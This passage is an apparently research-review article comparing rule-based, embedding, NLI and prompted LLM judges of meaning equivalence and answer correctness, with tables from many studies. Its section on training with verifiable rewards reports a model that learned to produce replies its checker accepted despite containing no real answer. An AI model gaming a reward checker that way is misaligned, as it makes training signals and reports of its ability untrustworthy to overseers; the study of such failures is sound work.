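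|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug is not safe" | No | Reject | 0.89 | Contradiction |
| "The medicine is harmless" | Nearly | Reject | 0.50 | No relation found |
| "It is false that the drug is not safe" | Yes | Reject | 0.62 | Equivalent |

An embedding judge compares two texts using the vectors (lists of numbers), u and v, that an embedding model produces for them. It computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors, u·v / (|u||v|). A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine near 0 usually means the texts are unrelated. Someone has to choose the cut-off for counting two texts as a match. BERTScore compares embeddings word by word, matching each word with the closest one in the other text. Words such as "safe" and "unsafe" occur in similar contexts, so a model that learns from context tends to place them close together.

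A judge built on an NLI model runs the model in both directions and accepts a pair only if each text entails the other. "The drug is safe and cheap" entails "The drug is safe", but the second does not entail the first, so the judge rejects the pair. Checking only the first direction would miss the difference.

A prompted judge is a language model that receives two texts and a question such as "Do these two sentences mean the same thing?", usually with an instruction to answer "yes" or "no".

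ParaPLUIE uses the same kind of question but reads the model's probabilities instead of its reply. Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025), in *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, define it as

ParaPLUIE = log [p(yes | prompt) / p(no | prompt)].

A positive score means "same meaning", and the distance from zero is meant to show confidence. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.03, the score is log 20, or about 3.0. The judge can compute this without generating any text. A model's loss on a text is minus the average log probability of its tokens. A prompt of T tokens followed by "yes" differs from the same prompt followed by "no" only in the last token, so the prompt's own probability cancels out:

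ParaPLUIE = (T + 1) × [loss(prompt + "no") − loss(prompt + "yes")].

This works only if each answer is a single token. The score can also change when the two sentences swap places, even though having the same meaning is symmetric.

### Scores for synonyms and opposites

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, automatically altered short descriptions of programming tasks from Stack Overflow. They replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, added or removed a negation, or translated the text into French. Word-overlap measures, embeddings and prompted models scored the similarity of each original and its altered version from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores, which should be high in the first two columns and low in the rest.

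| Judge | Synonyms | French translation | Negation added or removed | Antonyms | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| METEOR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

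As in the drug example, BLEU and METEOR score negated sentences far above synonyms, even though METEOR has a built-in list of synonyms. The embedding measures score the two about equally, so no cut-off would separate them. Only the prompted models score the synonyms clearly higher, by 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.64 for DeepSeek-V3.

The study's best-known figure, that some embedding methods accept opposites up to 99.9% of the time, comes from code rather than sentences. CodeBERT, an embedding model for code, compared programs before and after a small edit, such as turning a plus into a minus. The figure matches the average similarity of these pairs, 0.999, which is different from the share of pairs a judge would accept. CodeBERT gave 0.97 even to programs that solve different problems, so it scores nearly all code as similar. The prompted models were also less impressive on code. GPT-4o gave the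 altered programs an average of 0.62, about the same as the 0.63 it gave to pairs of simpler and more complex programs that do the same job.

Nikiema and colleagues report that embeddings wrongly accepted about 96% of the sentence pairs with different meanings. That rate is hard to reconcile with the similarity scores, because those pairs include the unrelated ones, and most of the embedding models gave unrelated pairs scores below 0.2.

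They also recommend a different distance measure for embeddings, because Euclidean distance lowered CodeBERT's scores for altered programs by 24%. But it also lowered the scores for equivalent programs, and the altered ones still scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.69. Switching from cosine similarity to Euclidean distance can't change the ranking when all the embeddings have length 1, as many text embeddings do. The squared Euclidean distance is then 2(1 − cosine), so both measures put the pairs in the same order.

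The prompted scores are not very stable either. In a second experiment with the same simple prompt, DeepSeek-V3's average score for unrelated pairs was 0.11, compared with 0.46 in the first. But the gap between the scores for synonyms and negation was large both times.

### Reversed and missing facts

*Semantic-KG* (Wei, Morrell and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) built longer texts from knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (benidipine, increases effect, bradycardia). The researchers took a small set of connected triples and removed or replaced some of the entities or relations. GPT-4o then wrote texts from the original and altered sets. The researchers kept a text only if GPT-4o could rebuild exactly the right triples from it. A person checked 100 texts and found 99 correct.

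In half of the pairs, both texts come from the same triples and are equivalent; in the other half, one text comes from the original triples and the other from the altered triples, so they are not equivalent. The table gives results for the largest of the four sets, which is about drugs. F1 here measures how well a judge's verdicts match the right answers, not word overlap. A judge that accepts every pair as equivalent scores 0.67.

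| Judge | Relation reversed | Relation missing | Entity replaced | Entity missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| BERTScore | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| DeBERTa (NLI model) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
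| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Reversing a relation changes "increases" to "decreases" and leaves the rest of the content the same. On these pairs, word overlap and embeddings did no better than a judge that accepts everything, while the larger prompted models and the NLI model did well. The share of altered pairs that a judge accepted is at most 2/F1 − 2, and equals this limit if the judge accepted every equivalent pair. GPT-4o therefore accepted at most 12% of the reversed pairs and Gemini at most 5%.

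The ranking changes when entities are missing, with GPT-4o and the NLI model doing much worse than ROUGE. Removing entities cut these texts from about 13 entities to fewer than six on average, so a word count alone would reveal most of the changes. A likely reason for GPT-4o's low score is its prompt, which defined texts as not similar if they describe "different concepts or different relationships". A text that only leaves facts out does neither. The NLI model's low score is expected from a check in one direction, because the full text entails the shorter one.

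Wei and colleagues conclude that prompted models are suited to finding contradictions, while simpler measures are enough to check whether two texts mention the same things. This advice depends on the prompt, because the models might have caught more missing facts if the prompt had said to count them as differences.

The results also depend on the subject. On a set about finance, ROUGE-1 scored just 0.06 on reversed relations, far below the 0.67 of a judge that accepts everything. The researchers had chosen its cut-off on separate validation pairs, which evidently led it to reject almost every equivalent pair in the test. On a set about animals and plants, GPT-4o scored 0.77 on replaced relations. Some of these replacements hardly contradict the original. For example, "has host" may become "co-occurs with", which is also true of a parasite and its host.

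### Swapped words and lookalike words

Lemesle and colleagues tested ParaPLUIE with Mistral 7B, a small open model, on pairs that people had labelled as paraphrases or not. One set, PAWS, contains many pairs with swapped words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Word-overlap F1 for this pair is 1. Two experts wrote another set by hand, intending it to be easy for people and hard for automatic measures. In one pair, "He can't take the joke" becomes "He can't take the joker".

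The error rates below were calculated from the published precision and recall. Edit distance counts the character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. The cut-offs for edit distance and BERTScore were chosen using the known answers to give the best accuracy on each set, while ParaPLUIE used its natural cut-off of zero.

| Judge | PAWS: wrongly accepted (%) | PAWS: wrongly rejected (%) | Handwritten: wrongly accepted (%) | Handwritten: wrongly rejected (%) |
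|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 6 | 59 | 100 | 0 |
| BERTScore | 14 | 62 | 50 | 37 |
| ParaPLUIE, no examples in prompt | 77 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| ParaPLUIE, six examples in prompt | 36 | 12 | 5 | 22 |

On the handwritten pairs, edit distance was useless and ParaPLUIE was clearly better. But on PAWS, Mistral accepted more than three quarters of the non-paraphrases as paraphrases until the researchers added examples to the prompt. Some of those examples came from PAWS, so part of the gain may come from seeing similar sentences. Within each class, ParaPLUIE's scores were at most weakly correlated with edit distance (−0.25 to 0.00 for the version with examples). BERTScore's correlations ranged from −0.86 to −0.55, so it still largely tracked how alike the sentences looked.

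A later study, *-PLUIE* (Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), tested word-based measures and prompted judges on the same pairs of French sentences, in which linguists had replaced the key word. In "Les enfants ont boulotté tous les gâteaux" (the children gobbled up all the cakes), the verb may become the synonym "mangé" (eaten) or the lookalike "boulonné" (bolted). Six of the seven words stay the same in both cases, so word-overlap F1 is 0.86 for both pairs and cannot distinguish the synonym from the lookalike.

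Edit distance, BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore accepted every pair, which gave them an accuracy of 33%. The prompted judges, Phi-4 and Llama 3 70B, scored 74% and 71% when they answered "yes" or "no". ParaPLUIE had similar accuracy with the same models and ran several times faster.

The 33% accuracy makes the surface measures look worse than they are, because the researchers chose each cut-off to maximise F1. A measure that can't tell paraphrases from other pairs gets its best F1 by accepting every pair, and only a third of the pairs are paraphrases. Rejecting every pair would have scored 66%, not far below the prompted judges. Phi-4 wrongly accepted about 14% of the non-paraphrases and wrongly rejected half of the paraphrases.

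The prompt may explain some of these rejections. In the English version in the appendix, the final question is whether the sentences "express the same network policy", wording from another of the study's tasks. The worked examples are also strict. One labels a pair as different because the second sentence calls a river "a mere insignificant stream".

### One altered sentence in a document

A judge that detects "not" in a single sentence may still give it little weight in a longer text. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, took passages of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and changed one sentence in each by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name with another of the same type. Seven prompted models scored each changed passage against its original from 0 to 100.

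All seven models penalised negation most and the swap of "and" and "or" least, but they used very different scales. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave a single sentence and its negation an average score of 18, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 52. In passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. A program that treats pairs scoring 90 or above as duplicates would miss nearly every inserted "not" if it used GPT-5.6 Sol, but would catch most of them if it used GPT-4o.

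A similarity score of 95 is sensible for two passages in which 18 of 19 sentences are identical, even if the remaining sentence makes the passages contradict each other. But a judge asked whether they mean the same thing should answer no. Someone who needs to catch a changed diagnosis in a medical record should ask about meaning rather than similarity.

Pairs that swap "and" and "or" show a clearer failure. If only one of P and Q is true, "P or Q" is true but "P and Q" is false. Aksoy and colleagues also tried a scoring guide that reserved its top band for "completely equivalent" documents, and Gemma 4 put 75% of the "and"/"or" pairs in that band. Some of those swaps may have made little practical difference, but a judge of literal meaning should not call the pairs completely equivalent.

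When the researchers put the altered sentence among sentences from an unrelated article, scores rose in 19 of 21 combinations of model and type of change. The researchers suggest that related sentences make the change look more serious by contradicting the altered sentence. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 deducted up to five or six points more when the change came early in the passage. The other models showed little or no such bias.

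To make scoring more objective, the researchers combined a prompted model with a rule. Gemma 4 extracted each document's facts as triples, and a program divided the number of triples the two documents shared by the total number of distinct triples. This failed even on identical documents, which should score 100 but averaged 58. The sentence "The half-built sloop was formally christened Stork on 25 May 1756" scored 33 against itself. Gemma attached the date to "the half-built sloop" in one pass and to "Stork" in the other, and the rule counted these as different facts. An altered document outscored an identical one of the same length about 40% of the time. The logic translations on SoLT also failed because the model had given one thing two names.

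### Logical, paraphrased, negated and synonym items

None of these studies tests a rule-based and a prompted judge on the same logical rewordings, free paraphrases, negations and synonyms. Nikiema and colleagues come closest. They test both kinds of judge on synonyms, negation and antonyms, but they include no logical rewordings, and their only free paraphrases are translations. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) reports tests of a prompted judge of literal truth on synonyms, changes of syntax and quantifiers, but with only 12 handmade sentences. The table therefore combines results from different experiments with the worked example about the drug.

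| Type of pair | Word overlap | Logic solver | Embedding similarity | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rewording | Low score because of the extra words | Accepts, if the formulas are right | Not tested | Not tested |
| Synonym | Low score because the words differ | Finds no relation without a dictionary | High score | Mostly accepts, but Phi-4 rejected half |
| "Not" added | High score because the other words match | Rejects | High score because the topic matches | Low score for single sentences, sometimes very high in long passages |
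| Facts left out | Low score if much is missing | Rejects, if it checks both directions | Mixed | Often accepts, unless told that omissions count |

The prompted judges' success with negation may not show that they understand it, because in nearly all of these pairs a "not" in only one sentence makes the meanings differ. A judge that marked down every unmatched "not" would do just as well, and Aksoy and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish such a judge from one that understands the sentences. Pairs such as "The number is even" and "The number is not odd" would distinguish them, because the two sentences mean the same thing although only one contains "not". Strong models answered "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?" very differently in Hasan and colleagues' test, which gives reason to doubt that they would treat every such pair as equivalent.

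## Rule-based and prompted judges on free-form answers

Unlike the controlled pairs, answers a model writes in its own words don't come with a known verdict, so people have to judge them. One question in the HotpotQA set asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the reference answer is "yes". Mistral 7B replied that Derrickson is an American director, that Wood was an American film-maker, and that they share a nationality. A reader would accept this, but exact match and word overlap both reject it because it doesn't contain the word "yes".

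### An NLI model with a word match

*Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) introduces DIVER-QA, a set of 3,000 answers with human verdicts. Five language models each answered 600 questions, 120 from each of five existing datasets. Three people judged whether each answer matched the reference answer, and the majority decided the verdict.

Their own judge combines an NLI model with a simple rule:

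P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = w₁s + w₂m + b.

Here s is the NLI model's probability that the answer entails the reference, and m is 1 if the reference appears word for word in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Balamurali and Cheng fitted the weights on 5,000 other HotpotQA questions, and the judge accepts an answer when P is above 0.5. (The published formula has no constant b, but with positive weights no answer could then score below 0.5.)

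According to the abstract and conclusion, this judge matches GPT-4o's accuracy of 89.9%. The results table instead lists 84.5% for the combined judge and 83.6% for GPT-4o, which are consistent with the table's other scores. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy, F1 and correlation scores, which together imply that people accepted about 73% of the answers.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
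|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | 28.5 | 98 | 0 |
| BERTScore | 48.8 | 67 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 56.2 | 37 | 63 |
| NLI model alone | 83.6 | 19 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 83.6 | 18 | 13 |
| NLI model with word match | 84.5 | 17 | 12 |
| Accepting everything | 73 | 0 | 100 |

The combined judge judged 27 more of the 3,000 answers correctly than GPT-4o, a difference small enough to call a tie. Adding the word match to the NLI model led it to accept about 46 more correct answers and about 18 more wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B accepted right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts did not help tell them apart.

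GPT-4o and Llama were at a disadvantage because they had to reply with a single digit and no reasoning. The comparison therefore shows that a small NLI model can match GPT-4o under this restriction, but GPT-4o might have done better if it had been allowed to explain its answers.

### What exact match rejects

In *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), five models each answered 300 questions from each of five sets, and three graduate students judged the 7,500 answers. The method has since been renamed CLEV. Exact match was lenient here, accepting any answer that contained a reference answer. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracies and are correct to within a few answers.

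| | Exact match accepts | Exact match rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People say correct (5,222) | 2,960 | 2,262 |
| People say wrong (2,278) | 11 | 2,267 |

Exact match almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 43% of the correct ones. Some rejected answers used a synonym, such as "atomic bomb" for "nuclear weapon", and others reordered the words, as in "School of Medicine at Harvard" for "Harvard Medical School". One of the few wrong answers it accepted gave 1944 as the year a war started, when the reference gave 1944 as the year it ended.

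Badshah and Sajjad report that exact match wrongly rejected 17.0% to 34.7% of answers, excluding those on FreshQA, a question set about recent events. On FreshQA, exact match scored the models 46 to 67 points lower than people did. These errors also changed the models' ranking. People rated Mixtral's answers the best of the five models, at 86.0% correct, while exact match put Mixtral fourth, at 18.6%.

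A looser rule rejects fewer correct answers (top right of the table) but accepts more wrong ones (bottom left). DIVER-QA and Badshah and Sajjad's study both accepted answers with a BERTScore above 0.5, but they used different language models to compute it. In DIVER-QA, this cut-off rejected two thirds of the correct answers. In Badshah and Sajjad's study, most of the errors were wrong answers accepted as correct, which made up 18% to 30% of all answers on HotpotQA. A cut-off chosen for one version of a measure can't be reused for another.

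Whether it is worse to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one depends on the use. A program that grades a quiz is unfair to students if it rejects correct paraphrases, but one that checks drug doses should reject a few correct answers rather than accept a wrong one.

The human labels also have limits, because the annotators judged answers mainly against the reference, not the truth. One question asks which other comic book the writer of *Crossed* wrote. GPT-3.5 answered *The Boys*, and the reference is *Preacher*. Garth Ennis wrote all three, so the answer is true, but a judge that follows the reference has to mark it wrong.

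### How stable are prompted judges?

Prompted judges came much closer to the human verdicts than exact match did, but they sometimes ignored the reference. When GPT-3.5 named Hermann Müller as the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles, Mistral 7B marked the answer wrong, although the reference was "Hermann Müller". Its explanation was that Müller had been chancellor and that someone else had signed, a kind of mistake that a string-matching rule can't make.

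Judges seem to do better when they explain their verdicts. When Badshah and Sajjad had GPT-3.5 include a brief explanation, it gave the same verdicts on 100 HotpotQA answers in all five runs. Without an explanation, 13% of its verdicts changed when they repeated the test, and its agreement with people (kappa) fell from 0.95 to 0.72. GPT-4o replied with only a single digit on DIVER-QA, so its results there may understate how well it can judge.

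As a remedy, Badshah and Sajjad use two models as judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, and add GPT-3.5 only when their verdicts differ, which happened for 1,318 of the 7,500 answers. Two matching votes are already a majority of three, so this must give the same verdicts as always using all three models. Yet on one set the reported scores are 88.2 for this method and 95.0 for the full vote. Either some verdicts changed between runs or one of the figures is wrong.

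*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges of altered texts. GPT-4o mini paraphrased responses, changed their layout or rewrote them so that the correct verdict reversed, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the results. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the four judges. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges decide whether a reply is harmful, and on PERSUADE they grade a school essay from 1 to 6.

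| Test | FORTRESS (%) | HarmBench (%) | PERSUADE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | 50.0 | 63.3 | – |
| Paraphrased | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Layout changed (three versions) | 72.5–82.5 | 50.0–61.7 | 35.0–52.5 |
| Same item repeated | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes hurt judges' performance more than paraphrases do. But judges scored below 40% on repeated, unaltered essays, so the grading itself accounts for much of the error. A judge that disagrees with the original label fails the paraphrase test even if it grades both wordings the same way. Only FORTRESS showed clearly lower scores on paraphrases than on repeated items.

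The result on the reversed items looks worse, since 50% on a yes-or-no question is chance level. Some of the rewrites may not have changed enough to reverse the verdict. The researchers say that safety guardrails limited the model that altered transcripts for another of their tests, and the same may have happened here. They describe the results as preliminary, and with about ten items per benchmark, one item moves a judge's score by roughly ten points. These judges also apply safety rules and grade essays, which differs from deciding whether two answers mean the same thing.

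### Rewording the judge's instructions

Rewording a judge's instructions can also change the question it is asked. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of the standard instructions for each of six families of judge, and people reviewed the rewordings. Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, judged material from 12 datasets using the original instructions and all four rewordings.

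Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Five runs with identical instructions reached a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average was 0.40 in the results table but 0.24 in the text. For judging whether an answer is correct, the average was 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3 to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120b. Ten people using the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

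The rewordings aren't all strict paraphrases. Judges are asked in one version whether a response is "understandable" and in another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal clause can be understandable without being easy, so a judge that reads literally should sometimes answer the two questions differently. People who compared the instructions rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100. The human annotators still agreed far more than the models did, so differences in literal meaning can't explain most of the gap.

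Kappa can also overstate instability when the correct verdict is the same for nearly every item. With the original wording, judges gave the same verdict as with most of the five versions 94.7% of the time on yes-or-no tasks, but only 44.0% of the time on tasks with a scale of grades. This difference is one reason to ask a judge for a yes or a no.

Rewording the prompt sometimes changed which model ranked best. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by the correctness of their answers on SQuAD, a reading test, and the ranking changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts. On one dialogue test it never changed. Each ranking is based on 100 examples, so models of similar quality could swap places after very few verdicts changed.

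Their remedy is to use all five wordings and keep a verdict only when more than half of them produce it. This gave the best correlation with human ratings on three datasets, at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for a plain average. But it leaves out the items with no majority verdict, which are probably the hardest. With these items included at their average score, the method beat the plain average on only one of the three datasets.

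### When a judge's errors become training signal

Judges also affect what models learn. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question, a checker rewards those it marks as matching a reference, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely, including any rewarded by mistake.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. In one of them, on the maths set MATH-500, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language model wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6%. If the errors are random, the strength of the training signal is

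J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate,

which is how much likelier a right answer is to earn the reward than a wrong one. J is about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model. At the same J, false acceptances do more damage. In an experiment on code with J at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

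Random judging errors mostly slow learning down. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors a model can learn to provoke are much worse, because training then rewards the model for provoking them and its real performance can collapse.

Rule-based checkers also disagree with one another. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example in which the reference was a list of ten numbers and the model wrote the same ten as two groups of five. Two rule-based checkers rejected this answer, while a third and OpenAI's o3 accepted it.

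Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the errors and their effect on training. They collected 8,000 answers to maths questions and used GPT-4o's verdicts as labels. To check GPT-4o, they compared 1,000 of its verdicts, some on science questions, with those of two people (kappa 0.93). On answers from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of those that the rules accepted were correct. But the rules accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. For example, they don't treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal.

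The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different checkers. The table gives the model's average score on six maths benchmarks at the best point of each run.

| Checker used in training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 |
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules, then an untrained 1.5B model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same model trained as a checker | 55.6 |

The trained checker was more accurate than the untrained one on a fixed set of answers but worse when used to train a model. After about 450 steps, the model being trained had found replies that the checker accepted even though they contained no real answer. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Another checker, trained to give a verdict without writing any reasoning, did not have this problem, and Huang and colleagues recommend that type. Explanations made GPT-3.5 a more consistent judge in Badshah and Sajjad's test,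 but in training they also give the model more to manipulate.

Adding the untrained model gave a 2.3-point gain, but the size of this gain is uncertain because more than a third of it comes from one benchmark, AIME24. The gain was larger, at 3.6 points, on science questions, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also reports that a strong model-based checker matters most where answers are hard to verify.

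Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, rewarded free-form answers during training with a simple rule, word-overlap F1. They considered this rule less reliable than a prompted judge, which they used for the final evaluation, but found that it trained the model effectively and ran much faster.

### Combining the judges

A combined judge would use each method where it is strongest, with rules comparing numbers, dates and multiple-choice letters, and a language model comparing open wording. A separate check would look for negation that reverses the meaning.

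Researchers have tested the first two parts together. Huang and colleagues use the model only on answers that the rules reject. On their fixed set of answers, this method recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. It increased training time by about a quarter. Balamurali and Cheng instead add the rule's verdict to the NLI model's score, so the decision depends on both.

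Having a model recheck every answer the rules reject can only reduce false rejections and add false acceptances. With the MATH-500 checkers, the combination would accept at least 33.6% of the wrong answers, so even if it accepted every correct answer, its J could be no higher than 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the rules alone. A model added to a rule therefore has to be strict. Gupta and Joshi point out that the developers of one such checker, TinyV, did not report how often it accepts wrong answers.

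None of these combined judges includes a separate negation check, though their rules would often need one. "It was not Hermann Müller" contains the reference "Hermann Müller", so the lenient form of exact match accepts it, and the word match raises its score in Balamurali and Cheng's judge. This error seems rare in ordinary question answering, with 11 wrong acceptances in 7,500 answers, but it would be more common where statements are often negated, as in medical notes.

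A check that rejected every unmatched "not" would wrongly reject "not odd" when the reference is "even". A better check would negate the answer and put both versions to the judge. A sentence and its negation can't both mean the same as the reference, so if the judge accepted both, the check would pass the case to a person. This would catch a judge that overlooks "not", but it would need a second query. It would also depend on negating the answer correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B often failed even to recognise the correct negation of a compound sentence.
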